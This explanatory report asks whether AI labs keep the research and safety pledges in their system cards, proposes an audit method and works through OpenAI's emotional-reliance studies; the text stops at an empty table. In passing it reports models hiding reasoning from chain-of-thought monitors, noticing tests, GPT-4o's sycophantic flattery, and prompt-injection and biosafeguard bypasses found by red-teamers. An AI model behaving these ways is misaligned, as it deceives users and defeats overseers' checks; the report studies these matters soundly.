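# Do AI labs follow through on the research and safety plans announced in their system cards?

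## What do AI companies promise in their safety documents?

A system card is the safety document that an AI company publishes when it releases a new model. It covers the tests the company ran, the risks it knows about and the safeguards it put in place. Some companies call it a "model card" instead, and the term can vary even within one company. Anthropic corrected "model card" to "system card" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6.

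Companies also use system cards to announce future work. A company that finds a problem in a model often writes that it will study, fix or monitor the problem, and then releases the model anyway. A pledge is a statement in a safety document that the company will do something, or plans or intends to. Outsiders can sometimes check whether the company followed through, because the card and much of the later work are public.

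### System cards, safety frameworks and Risk Reports

System cards are long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model, released with two levels of safeguards) runs to more than 200 pages. It has chapters on catastrophic risk, hacking ability, harmful requests, the model's behaviour when it acts on its own as an agent, and the model's possible welfare. OpenAI publishes its cards as web pages and keeps editing them. It released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and had revised it on three dates by the end of the month. OpenAI also added a section to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) more than eight months after the model's release.

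A safety framework is a company's standing policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. Unlike a system card, it applies to successive models. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. The framework sets the thresholds, and the company uses the system card to report where it judges a particular model to fall. Astra, for instance, was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also has chapters on the company's recommendations for the whole industry, its Frontier Safety Roadmap (a public list of dated, non-binding safety goals), and Risk Reports.

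A Risk Report is Anthropic's periodic assessment of the danger from all its relevant models together. The August 2026 report covers the company's models and actions as of 15 July. When Anthropic releases a model between reports, it uses the model's system card to explain how the release changes the last report's conclusions. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that Risk Reports go beyond system cards because they assess overall risk.

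Few people will read a 200-page system card, and OpenAI published a much shorter summary of the Astra card, *Safety overview* (2026), on the same day. Journalists, analysts and independent commentators do use the full cards. Gonzales (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, told readers of the trade site eWeek that the more consequential details of the launch were in the safety disclosures. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, draws on the card to brief business buyers. Independent commentators probably read the cards most closely. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, on the forum LessWrong, is part of a running series of card reviews. *GPT-6 Astra*, on the same forum, argues that several of OpenAI's claims went beyond its evidence, including the claim that the model cannot hide its reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

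Frameworks and Risk Reports seem to have a narrower audience of policy researchers and people who follow the companies closely. Risk Reports can also have official readers. According to Anthropic's change log, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, has been able to request an external review of them since April 2026.

### What counts as a pledge

Most sentences in a system card are not pledges. For example, OpenAI wrote that 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement had tested how useful GPT-5 was for planning violent attacks. That claim could be false, but it describes past work and doesn't commit OpenAI to doing anything further.

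An if-then rule is easy to mistake for a pledge because it usually contains the words "we will". Unlike a pledge, which a company must carry out whether or not anything goes wrong, it requires action only if its condition is met. OpenAI wrote that if it saw repeated requests for harmful biological information, it would recommend that the developers concerned attach an identifier to each of their end users, and that it might cut off developers who declined. If no such requests ever arrive, OpenAI can keep its word without doing anything. Frameworks contain many such rules, and occasionally one takes effect. The Preparedness Framework required safeguards even for use inside OpenAI because of Astra's hacking ability and its capacity to act alone, and OpenAI paused internal work that did not comply until it did.

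Some pledges are *study pledges*, in which a company promises to investigate or measure something. OpenAI made one after finding that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Reasoning models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, and Astra's chain of thought less often contained evidence of misbehaviour that a monitoring system could detect. OpenAI listed several lines of research in response and added: "We plan to share more about our approach in the coming months." In 2024, it had pledged to study users' emotional reliance on its model GPT-4o.

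A *safeguard pledge* is a promise to add or keep a protection. For example, OpenAI trains its models to prioritize a developer's instructions over a user's, and one of its tests checks whether a malicious user can extract a secret the model was told to protect. The faster of the two main GPT-5 models, gpt-5-main, did worse than before on tests like this one, and OpenAI wrote: "We will follow up with a fix to improve these behaviors."

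A *monitoring pledge* is a promise to keep watching for a problem after release. OpenAI tested Astra on difficult conversations drawn from real use, in categories where it worries about harmful answers, and then wrote, "We continue monitoring these categories after launch." This counts as a monitoring pledge, even though it is in the present tense, because OpenAI wrote it before the launch.

In other cases, the present tense makes it unclear whether a statement is a promise. When experts questioned Mythos 5.1 on biology, it tended to offer over-optimistic plans and dismiss practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Anthropic wrote that it was "actively pursuing remedies". Strictly, this describes only what staff were doing on the day of publication. Most readers will take it to mean that remedies are on the way, and it seems fair to treat it as a weak safeguard pledge, though Anthropic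 could reasonably object that it never promised any remedies.

### How firmly the wording binds

The firmest wording names both an act and a moment. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a blog post from before the model's release, the company said it would share more about its testing in the system card "at launch". The card appeared on launch day, and anybody could look. Calendar dates seem to be scarce in the cards themselves, where "soon", "in the near future" and "in the coming months" are more typical. The usual wordings, from firmest to loosest, go roughly like this:

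| Wording | Example | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| "We will", with a date or event | OpenAI, before Astra: more details of testing "at launch" | The moment passes and nothing appears |
| "We will", with no date | OpenAI, on GPT-5: "We will follow up with a fix" | Later models have the same fault and the company never mentions a fix |
| "We plan to" | OpenAI, on Astra: "We plan to share more" | A long silence, with room to argue about how long |
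| "We intend to" | Anthropic, on Mythos 5.1: "We intend to deprecate" a biology test | The company does the opposite and gives no reason |
| "We may", "future work could" | Anthropic, on Opus 4.6: "We may build more tasks" | Nothing |

The people who write system cards may well use "plan" and "intend" interchangeably, so readers shouldn't infer much from the choice between them, even though "plan" suggests that someone has worked out the steps and "intend" implies only a decision. The bottom row is different because a company that writes "we may" tells readers what it is considering without promising anything.

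How binding a pledge is depends on its timing and scope as well as its verb. "We plan to share more in the coming months" is arguably more binding than an undated "we will", because after a year of silence a reader can say that the promised period has passed. A single word can also change a pledge's scope. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic restated a commitment it had made with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. A few days later it corrected the restatement from "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models". The correction matched the original commitment, which left room for disagreement about which models count as "frontier".

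Other promises sound firm but omit a detail needed to check them. OpenAI wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. This is a stronger commitment than anything in the table, but it is conditional, and OpenAI did not say what the limit is, so no outsider could tell when the company had crossed it.

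### Should anyone hold companies to their plans?

Pledges matter mainly because readers can accept them in place of evidence that is missing on the day of release. Readers see that the company has announced work on a known gap and accept the release as reasonable.

Opus 4.6 is the clearest case. Under its framework, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had roughly reached the test scores that Anthropic had set as a simple way to rule this out, so Anthropic relied instead on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do it. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already pledged to write a sabotage risk report for each more capable frontier model, so that compliance with its policy would not rest on difficult and subjective judgements. The report for Opus 4.6 was not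 yet available when the model came out, so readers had only the promise of a safety argument until Anthropic added a link to the report on 10 February.

OpenAI released GPT-5 with known vulnerabilities that it was still working to fix. Two outside groups spent two weeks attacking ChatGPT with prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. They reported 47 findings, of which 10 were notable. OpenAI made some changes before release and described the rest as "additional work planned". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found one way past every layer of the safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI was still patching it when the system card came out. OpenAI gave another reason for going ahead with the release, saying that anyone developing that attack would have triggered numerous flags and eventually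 lost their account, but readers in August 2025 could not verify the patch.

The gap is wider with Astra, and the pledge is vaguer. OpenAI measured how well its models can follow orders about what to write in their own chains of thought, an ability that would help a model hide its reasoning from a monitor. Among chains of similar, medium length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it was confident in releasing Astra anyway, because it did better than its predecessor on tests of whether a model respects restrictions. But such tests are weaker evidence when a model suspects it is being tested, and Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Astra voiced that suspicion in 41.1% of samples at one high setting of reasoning effort. Because of this and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests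 were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI never said that the release depended on its planned research into monitoring, but readers of the card are likely to give that research some weight, and the company admitted to "real uncertainty" about whether it would succeed.

Companies also benefit from making pledges. AI Lab Watch, a site that lists AI companies' commitments, argues that companies should announce their good actions as well as take them, because announcing makes them more likely to act, earns them credit and encourages competitors to do the same. The site adds that companies should show they are doing what they announced. Because the credit comes with the announcement, a company can get most of the benefit without doing the work if nobody checks. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in 2026, the blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the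 new version broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions.

However, a research plan is a forecast, made before the researchers know what they will find. For example, the biology test that Anthropic intends to drop measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade the screening done by gene-synthesis companies. Anthropic has come to doubt that a high score means the designs would work in a real laboratory. If the company had promised to run this test on every model indefinitely, it would now have to publish results it does not trust. A company may also replace a goal because it has met it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had launched the "moonshot" research projects on its Roadmap, and it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the projects.

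According to GovAI, Anthropic also argues that some of its older commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. For that reason, it dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. There is also a risk that a company harshly criticized for every plan it abandons will publish fewer plans, leaving outsiders less informed.

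These are good reasons to let companies change their plans, but not to let them drop plans without saying so. Anthropic's notice about the moonshot projects shows that a few sentences can be enough. AI Lab Watch suggests that companies clearly separate plans from binding commitments. When they are unsure about a commitment, it suggests making it conditional on warning signs or on an assurance that the other leading companies will do the same. Flexibility can also discourage scrutiny. For example, thezvi studied the exact text of a new framework less closely than usual because its basic design principle was flexibility.

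The forecast argument also fits pledges to study a problem much better than pledges to add a safeguard. OpenAI could not know in September 2026 what it would learn from its research on monitoring. But it does know whether it ever shipped a fix for the way GPT-5 ranks its instructions, and it could say so if the fix failed.

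## How can an outsider tell whether a pledge was kept?

An outsider can judge a pledge only by what the company publishes or visibly changes. Political scientists have long faced a similar limit when they check election manifestos against laws, budgets and ministry reports. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016) compiled 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns in 12 countries. They found that governing parties at least partly fulfilled 59% of their pledges, which contradicts the popular view that parties routinely break their promises.

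The method for checking election manifestos is to find the pledges and then test each one, and it carries over to system cards fairly well. The main difference is that every manifesto pledge is due by the next election, while many pledges in system cards have no deadline.

### From a list of cards to a verdict

Before looking at any outcomes, the auditor writes down which cards the audit covers and the date on which the search for evidence stops. Otherwise, an auditor who already knows of a broken promise will be tempted to include the card that contains it. Starting from a list of model releases is safer than starting from a list of cards, because a company can release a model before its card. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes an apparent case at Google. The company updated its Deep Think system and pointed to safety tests of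 an earlier model. A week later it published a card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested that Deep Think had been running on a new model.

An audit's cut-off date should leave companies enough time to act. Pétry and Duval's *To What Extent Do Political Parties Fulfill Their Campaign Promises?* tracked a Canadian government for a little over three years. The government fulfilled an average of 14 pledges per quarter in its first year, six in its second and eight in its third. An audit that stopped after one year would have missed about half of the fulfilled pledges.

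Next, the auditor copies out every sentence that contains a phrase such as "we will", "we plan" or "we intend". Some of these sentences, such as "we will describe the results below", aren't pledges. The search also misses some pledges. OpenAI's pledge to keep monitoring Astra after launch is in the present tense and contains none of these phrases, so someone still has to read the whole card.

Researchers disagree about how firm a statement must be to count as a pledge. Thomson and colleagues accept "we support" and "we favor" if the support is unequivocal. Pétry and Duval accept "we will" but reject "will consider" and "should". For system cards, it seems reasonable to count "plan" and "intend", because companies often announce research in those words, but not "may" or "could".

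Whether anyone could test a promise matters more than its verb. Thomson and colleagues dismiss "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families" as rhetoric, despite its firm verb. Pétry and Duval add that the test must come from the people who wrote the promise, not from the researcher. Under this demanding rule, only 17% of the statements in the five manifestos they studied qualified as pledges.

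For each pledge, the auditor records the exact wording, the kind (study, safeguard or monitoring), the deadline and the test of completion. For example, OpenAI wrote that it planned to share more about its research on monitoring Astra "in the coming months". An auditor could file this as a study pledge and read the phrase as twelve months at most, which puts the deadline at 3 September 2027. The test could be whether OpenAI has published a more detailed description of its approach than the card gave. Another auditor might allow only six months. Either choice is defensible as long as the auditor makes it before searching and applies it to every company.

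Some pledges give no indication of timing. For these, a workable default deadline is the release of the company's next comparable model, because the company then writes another card and can report back in it.

The auditor then searches the company's later system cards, research papers, release notes and help pages, along with archived copies of pages that have changed. The auditor should search the same places for every pledge and log them. Otherwise, obscure pledges will look broken because they were searched less thoroughly than famous ones. It also makes sense to send the company the draft verdicts, since its staff may know of a document that the auditor missed. Finally, the auditor assigns each pledge one outcome code.

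### The seven outcome codes

| Code | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Kept | The company did what it said by the deadline, and public evidence shows this |
| Kept late | The company did all of it after the deadline but before the audit's cut-off date |
| Kept in part | The company did some of it, or a weaker version |
| Changed openly | The company gave public notice that it was dropping or replacing the pledge |
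| Not kept | The deadline passed with nothing delivered, or the company acted against its word |
| Still open | The deadline falls after the cut-off date |
| Cannot be told | The pledge concerns internal work that leaves no public trace |

"Kept in part" is a broad category. Pétry and Duval use a similar one for compromises and for actions that fall short of the promise. Canada's Conservatives, for instance, promised to implement the Information Commissioner's recommendations on access to information but implemented only some. An AI company that promised a study of two risks and published results on one would fall into the same category.

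A pledge counts as "changed openly" only if there is a notice that readers could find without already knowing about the change, such as a change log entry or a paragraph in a later card. Omitting the old sentence from a new version of the policy does not qualify. The code means only that the company was candid about the change, and its reasons for the change may still be poor. If the notice came after the deadline, the auditor should record that too.

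The hardest decision is how to interpret a company's silence. If the company promised to publish something, silence after the deadline means that it did not keep the pledge, because outsiders would be able to see a publication. But if it promised to keep monitoring a category of conversations, silence is no evidence either way, because the monitoring could be continuing without outsiders seeing it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, a 2026 position paper, uses the term "right-scaling the claim" for reducing a conclusion to what the accessible evidence can support. The verdict "cannot be told" applies this principle to pledges.

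A pledge that outsiders can't verify may still have been kept, since companies have legitimate reasons to keep some safety work confidential. An auditor with inside access could settle many of these cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a public tracker where an oversight body would show each company's stated policies alongside its auditor's latest conclusions.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor finds 20 pledges in one company's cards. (The company and all the numbers in this example are invented.) The company kept 8 of them, kept 1 late, kept 3 in part, changed 2 openly and did not keep 2. Another 2 are still open and 2 cannot be told. That leaves 16 decided pledges, and the auditor can report any of these percentages:

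| What the auditor counts as a success | Share of all 20 | Share of the 16 decided |
|---|---|---|
| Kept on time (8) | 40% | 50% |
| Kept on time or late (9) | 45% | 56% |
| The same, plus kept in part (12) | 60% | 75% |
| The same, plus changed openly (14) | 70% | 88% |

Looking at the same 20 pledges, a critic could truthfully write that the company kept 40% of them, and the company could reply, just as truthfully, that it had honoured or openly revised 88% of those that anyone can judge. A neutral writer might settle on 56%.

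The choice of denominator alone changes the result by 10 to 18 percentage points, depending on the row. The definition of success has a larger effect, about 30 points in the first column and 38 in the second.

The fairest single figure is probably 9 of 16, because it leaves out pledges that aren't due yet and doesn't count an abandoned pledge as a success. But it also leaves out pledges that nobody can check, which rewards companies for making them. If the company had worded its 2 broken pledges that way, they would have counted as "cannot be told", and its score would have risen from 56% to 64% (9 of 14). The remedy is to publish all seven counts next to the percentage.

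The auditor can also show the uncertainty by giving a range. The company's share of kept pledges would be 65% (13 of 20) if it kept all 4 undecided ones, and 45% (9 of 20) if it kept none of them.

According to The Week's *Do politicians keep their promises?*, one study of the British Conservatives' 2017 manifesto found that the government had fulfilled 69% of its pledges. Weighting the pledges by how much voters cared about them lowered the figure to 48%. For instance, the government had kept a promise to make maps of school buildings available to parents but had broken one to cut net migration below 100,000. Policy Tracker, a volunteer group that also counted more subjective statements, reported that the government had fulfilled 29% and that another 55% were "in progress".

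Weighting pledges by importance would matter for system cards too, since a promise to repair a safeguard matters more than a promise to add a chart to the next card. But there is no obvious group whose priorities should set the weights, so it is probably better to count all pledges equally and report the important ones individually.

### Where the verdicts can go wrong

Vague wording is likely to cause the most trouble. *ML-Promise* (Seki, Shu et al., 2025) labelled promises in the environmental and social reports of companies from five countries. In the set of labels it tabulated, 53% of the promises either gave readers no particular date on which to check or had visibly been kept already. AI companies' pledges may be no easier to check.

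To check a vague pledge, an auditor has to invent a test, and the company can fairly object to being held to it. But if the auditor excludes every vague pledge, only the clearest ones remain, and those may also be the ones the company was surest of keeping. The least bad option may be to leave out the statements that nobody could test and publish a list of them, so that readers can see how much of the card is untestable.

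Companies can also edit their pages without telling anyone. People of Color in Tech (2025) reported in March that Anthropic had removed several commitments from its Transparency Hub, including promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had spotted the change. Deleting a promise doesn't break it, but anyone who checked only the current page would not have known it had existed. The auditor therefore needs a dated copy of every card from the day of its release, especially OpenAI's, which the company keeps editing.

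Software can flag edits to a lab's website, but a person has to interpret them. In September 2026, the monitoring site ConductAtlas (2026) logged the removal of several system cards from the list on OpenAI's safety page. OpenAI had only moved the links behind a "Load more" button, and the documents were still available.

A company may also keep a pledge by doing something it would have done anyway. Thomson and colleagues found that governing parties at least partly fulfilled 89% of their pledges to leave things as they were. Such pledges made up 755 of the 8,547 studied, and excluding them lowers the overall rate from 59% to 56%. The equivalents in system cards are promises to keep a safeguard or continue monitoring. An auditor should count these separately from promises to do something new.

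A pledge can also come true even if making it changed nothing. In the German election data, 45% of opposition parties' pledges were at least partly fulfilled, even though those parties were not in government. Some matched the government's own pledges, and others concerned uncontroversial measures that any government would have passed. It is therefore useful to check what an AI company's competitors did. If three of them shipped the same protection in the same months without promising it, the company's pledge probably made little difference. The pledge should still be coded as "kept", but it is weak evidence that pledges change what companies do.

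The last problem is that careful people will code the same text differently. Thomson and colleagues gave nine researchers part of one Canadian manifesto and found that pairs of them agreed on 74% of the pledges on average. Agreement about outcomes was 93% when seven researchers each judged 40 pledges as fully, partly or not fulfilled. So it seems harder to agree on what counts as a pledge than on whether it was kept.

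The 93% probably overstates the method's reliability, though. The researcher responsible for each country gave the others the evidence for its pledges, so the test measured whether people judged the same evidence alike, not whether they would have found the same documents. They also had three codes to choose from, not seven. For system cards, much of the disagreement is likely to come from the search. Two people should therefore do the extraction, search and coding independently, with a third to settle disputes, and publish how often they disagreed. In the invented example, changing one pledge from "kept" to "kept in part" lowers the 56% to 50%.

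Readers also need to know who did the audit. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on AI evaluations from 0 to 2 for how fully they disclosed the circumstances of the evaluations. The reports averaged 0.15 on how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Anyone who audits AI companies' pledges should disclose whether those companies or their competitors have ever funded or employed them.

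### What researchers have counted so far

Nobody appears to have published a count of the pledges in system cards with their outcomes. The closest work instead tests the claims companies make about their models at release.

*From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury's paper for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers to see whether a reader could validate each claim using only the information released with it. Chaudhury scored the claims on a six-field reproducibility rubric and found that only 21%, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of how the developer ran the test, and missing access to the test conditions.

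A claim that fails this audit may still be true. The audit covers only about five claims per developer, too few to rank companies, and Chaudhury presents it as a proof of concept. Most importantly, its rule of using only what came with the claim can't work for a pledge, because evidence that a company kept it can only arrive later. The 21% figure therefore doesn't measure how many pledges companies keep. Auditors of pledges will probably still run into unclear wording, since developers were often unclear even about tests they had already run.

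Safety claims may be especially hard to check. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, another 2026 ICML paper, rated 412 claims on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project. Mahule judged 38% of all claims to be well supported, but only 26% of the safety claims. The overall figure is higher than Chaudhury's, but the two papers used different documents and scales, so they don't contradict each other.

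Other projects have studied related questions. The Norwegian research institute Simula compared Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable the documents were (*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades whole companies. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Researchers have also scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they made to the White House.

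ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* lists broken promises and inconsistent statements by AI companies and their leaders. An outsider can use such lists to find cases, but not to work out how often companies break their promises, because nobody has counted the promises that the same companies kept.

Counts of broken pledges can also make the more open companies look worse. AI Lab Watch, which keeps a page of "integrity incidents" at AI companies, warns that OpenAI and Anthropic have more entries partly because they make more commitments. Its author knew of no such incidents at xAI, apart from Elon Musk's personal conduct, and attributed this to the company never talking about safety. The author had planned to compare the companies overall but gave up because they had little confidence in such judgements. A percentage of kept pledges would also favour companies that promise little, since a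 company that made one easy promise and kept it would score 100%.

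## What did OpenAI do after warning that users might become emotionally reliant on ChatGPT?

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its system card on 8 August, while it was testing spoken conversations with a small group of users. In earlier tests, some people had talked to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. One told it, "This is our last day together." The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) described such remarks as apparently harmless but worth studying over longer periods. OpenAI thought that a relationship with an AI might comfort lonely people but might also weaken their healthy relationships, and that a model that remembers personal details and completes tasks for users could make them dependent on it.

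After the warning, OpenAI wrote, "We intend to further study the potential for emotional reliance". In the same sentence, it said it would study how audio might affect behaviour as the company combined it more closely with the product's other features. It set no date and did not promise to publish anything, so it could have done the research without outsiders knowing. At the end of the card, OpenAI said of GPT-4o's risks in general, "we will continue to monitor and update mitigations in accordance with the evolving landscape."

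### The studies of March 2025

OpenAI published results on 21 March 2025, a little over seven months after the system card. It had worked with the MIT Media Lab on two studies, an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT conversations and a controlled trial. OpenAI staff co-wrote both papers, so neither is quite the independent academic work that the card had also called for.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people use the chatbot in an emotional way. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations. An AI model answered up to 25 set questions about each one, such as whether the user seemed lonely or whether ChatGPT had used a pet name like "honey". This produced about 36 million answers on more than 3 million conversations. OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional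 well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports nearly 40 million "interactions", which seems to count the answers, not the conversations.

Phang and colleagues focused on Advanced Voice Mode, the spoken version of ChatGPT. They followed anyone who ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on any day, and compared these people with a random sample of voice users. They also received 4,076 replies to a survey. Even among the roughly 6,000 heavy users, most almost never showed the emotional signs that the classifiers looked for. Only the top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Users who called ChatGPT a friend in the survey also tended to show more of these signs. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in these people's lives had encouraged this behaviour.

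The trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was meant to give better evidence of cause and effect. The researchers recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that harms the user.

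Contrary to what the card's warning might suggest, people in the voice groups ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, for the same amount of daily use. On the five-point dependence scale, they scored 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice and 0.11 lower with the engaging one. The advantage faded with longer use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialized less and had more problematic use than comparable text users. On the live platform, most emotional signs had been three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice in the first place.

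Participants who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the trial, and they socialized less. The trial gives weaker evidence that usage time caused these differences than it does for its other findings, because the researchers assigned people a mode and a topic, not an amount of time. People who socialized less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more, so socializing less may be partly a cause of heavier use.

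The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain it. Low use is a bigger problem for studying emotional reliance. The average participant spent only 5.32 minutes a day with ChatGPT, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. If reliance is concentrated in a small group of very heavy users, as the platform data suggest, such a trial will include few of them. Both studies also excluded anyone who reported being under 18.

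OpenAI did study emotional reliance, and in more depth than the pledge required. It is less clear whether it kept the part of the pledge about audio. OpenAI had promised to look at audio in combination with other features, just after naming memory as a possible cause of dependence. The trial left memory switched on without testing its effect. The researchers listed personalization, including memory, among the things they would handle differently if they ran the trial again.

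### What happened to ChatGPT in the meantime

Phang and colleagues warned that a chatbot could exploit people's social instincts, for example through flattery, to win better ratings. In late April 2025, about five weeks after the studies came out, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic in roughly this way. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also admitted that it had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off.

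This did not break OpenAI's pledge, which was only to study reliance, but it suggests that the research had not yet changed how the company decided whether an update was ready to release.

Something similar happened when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protest, describes people who experienced the change as the loss of a particular individual. One user had a companion called Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui." Another compared the switch to meeting a new person.

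The study draws on people who were upset enough to protest, so it can't show how common such attachment was. But OpenAI had an earlier hint from the November 2024 survey, nine months before it removed GPT-4o. Both heavy and ordinary voice users had seemed sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, with heavy users slightly more so.

### What the October 2025 figures measure

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said it was working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress and on making the model safer in these areas. This is a weak pledge because it describes work already under way, but OpenAI's follow-up was unusually clear. It updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, and on 27 October it published the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which begins by citing the earlier statement and presents the update as the result of that work.

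OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's responses. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), an OpenAI blog post, reports that poor responses fell by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 65% in those about self-harm and suicide, and about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. A poor response is one that does not fully comply with OpenAI's own guidelines. For emotional reliance, the guidelines aim to distinguish healthy use from signs of an exclusive attachment that harms someone's relationships, well-being or obligations.

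The 65–80% figures are OpenAI's estimates from live ChatGPT traffic, and the company did not explain in any detail how it graded the responses. It also reported two other kinds of test. For emotional reliance, the three give quite different results:

| What OpenAI tested | Who graded it | Older model | Fall in poor responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live ChatGPT traffic | OpenAI's own estimate | GPT-5, 15 August version | About 80% |
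| A new set of difficult conversations | AI models | GPT-5, 15 August version | About 95% |
| 507 responses in difficult conversations | Clinicians | GPT-4o | 42% |

The 95% comes from the addendum, where the share of acceptable responses rose from 0.507 to 0.976, so failures fell from 49.3% to 2.4%. This probably overstates the improvement, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and the older model was bound to score poorly. A new model could do better on those cases and still fail on others outside the test. OpenAI cautioned that error rates on the test do not represent ordinary traffic.

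The clinicians' figure is probably the most informative of the three because it rests on human judgement. It isn't directly comparable with the others, since the clinicians compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, not with the August version of GPT-5. The 170 experts were also less independent than outside reviewers would have been, because they belonged to OpenAI's own network of physicians and psychologists and wrote ideal responses as well as rating the model's. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 71–77% of responses. OpenAI calls this "fair", which seems right because people choosing between "desirable" and "undesirable" would often agree by chance.

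All three measures point to an improvement, and it seems very likely that ChatGPT's responses did improve by some amount. But the March studies examined what happens to the people who use ChatGPT, and these measures only cover how it responds. A model can give better answers to someone who is emotionally reliant on it without making that person any less reliant.

OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It gave the same estimate for users whose conversations included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. One press report, *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*, converted the suicide estimate into a number of people. The same conversion gives around a million people a week with possible signs of heightened emotional attachment.

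### Emotional reliance in later system cards

In the October post, OpenAI also pledged to add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. It started with the GPT-5.1 card in November 2025, and the cards from August and September 2026 still covered the topic.

The test has changed, however. Originally, AI graders checked the model's final response in a fixed conversation. By August 2026, OpenAI was using another AI model to play a difficult user over a long conversation, and it counted the share of all the tested model's messages that complied with OpenAI's policies. This is a better test of emotional reliance, which is likely to build up over many exchanges. It also responds to OpenAI's admission that its safeguards worked less well in long conversations. But the new scores can't be compared with the 0.976 from October 2025.

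OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card, does allow comparisons between recent models, because the company ran the new test on several of them:

| Model | Emotional reliance score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.987 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.965 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.988 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.989 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 0.961 |

GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the model it replaced. The share of messages that broke OpenAI's policies rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, though OpenAI did not find this difference statistically significant. Its score on self-harm fell from 0.967 to 0.901, which was a significant drop. OpenAI released the model anyway because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and it said it would investigate why the trials and these results differed.

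Four weeks later, in the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the new model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The section with those results doesn't mention the disagreement. Four weeks is a short time for such an investigation, but OpenAI could easily forget a small pledge like this once a newer model has better scores.

### Which parts did OpenAI keep?

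| Pledge | Made | First public result | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
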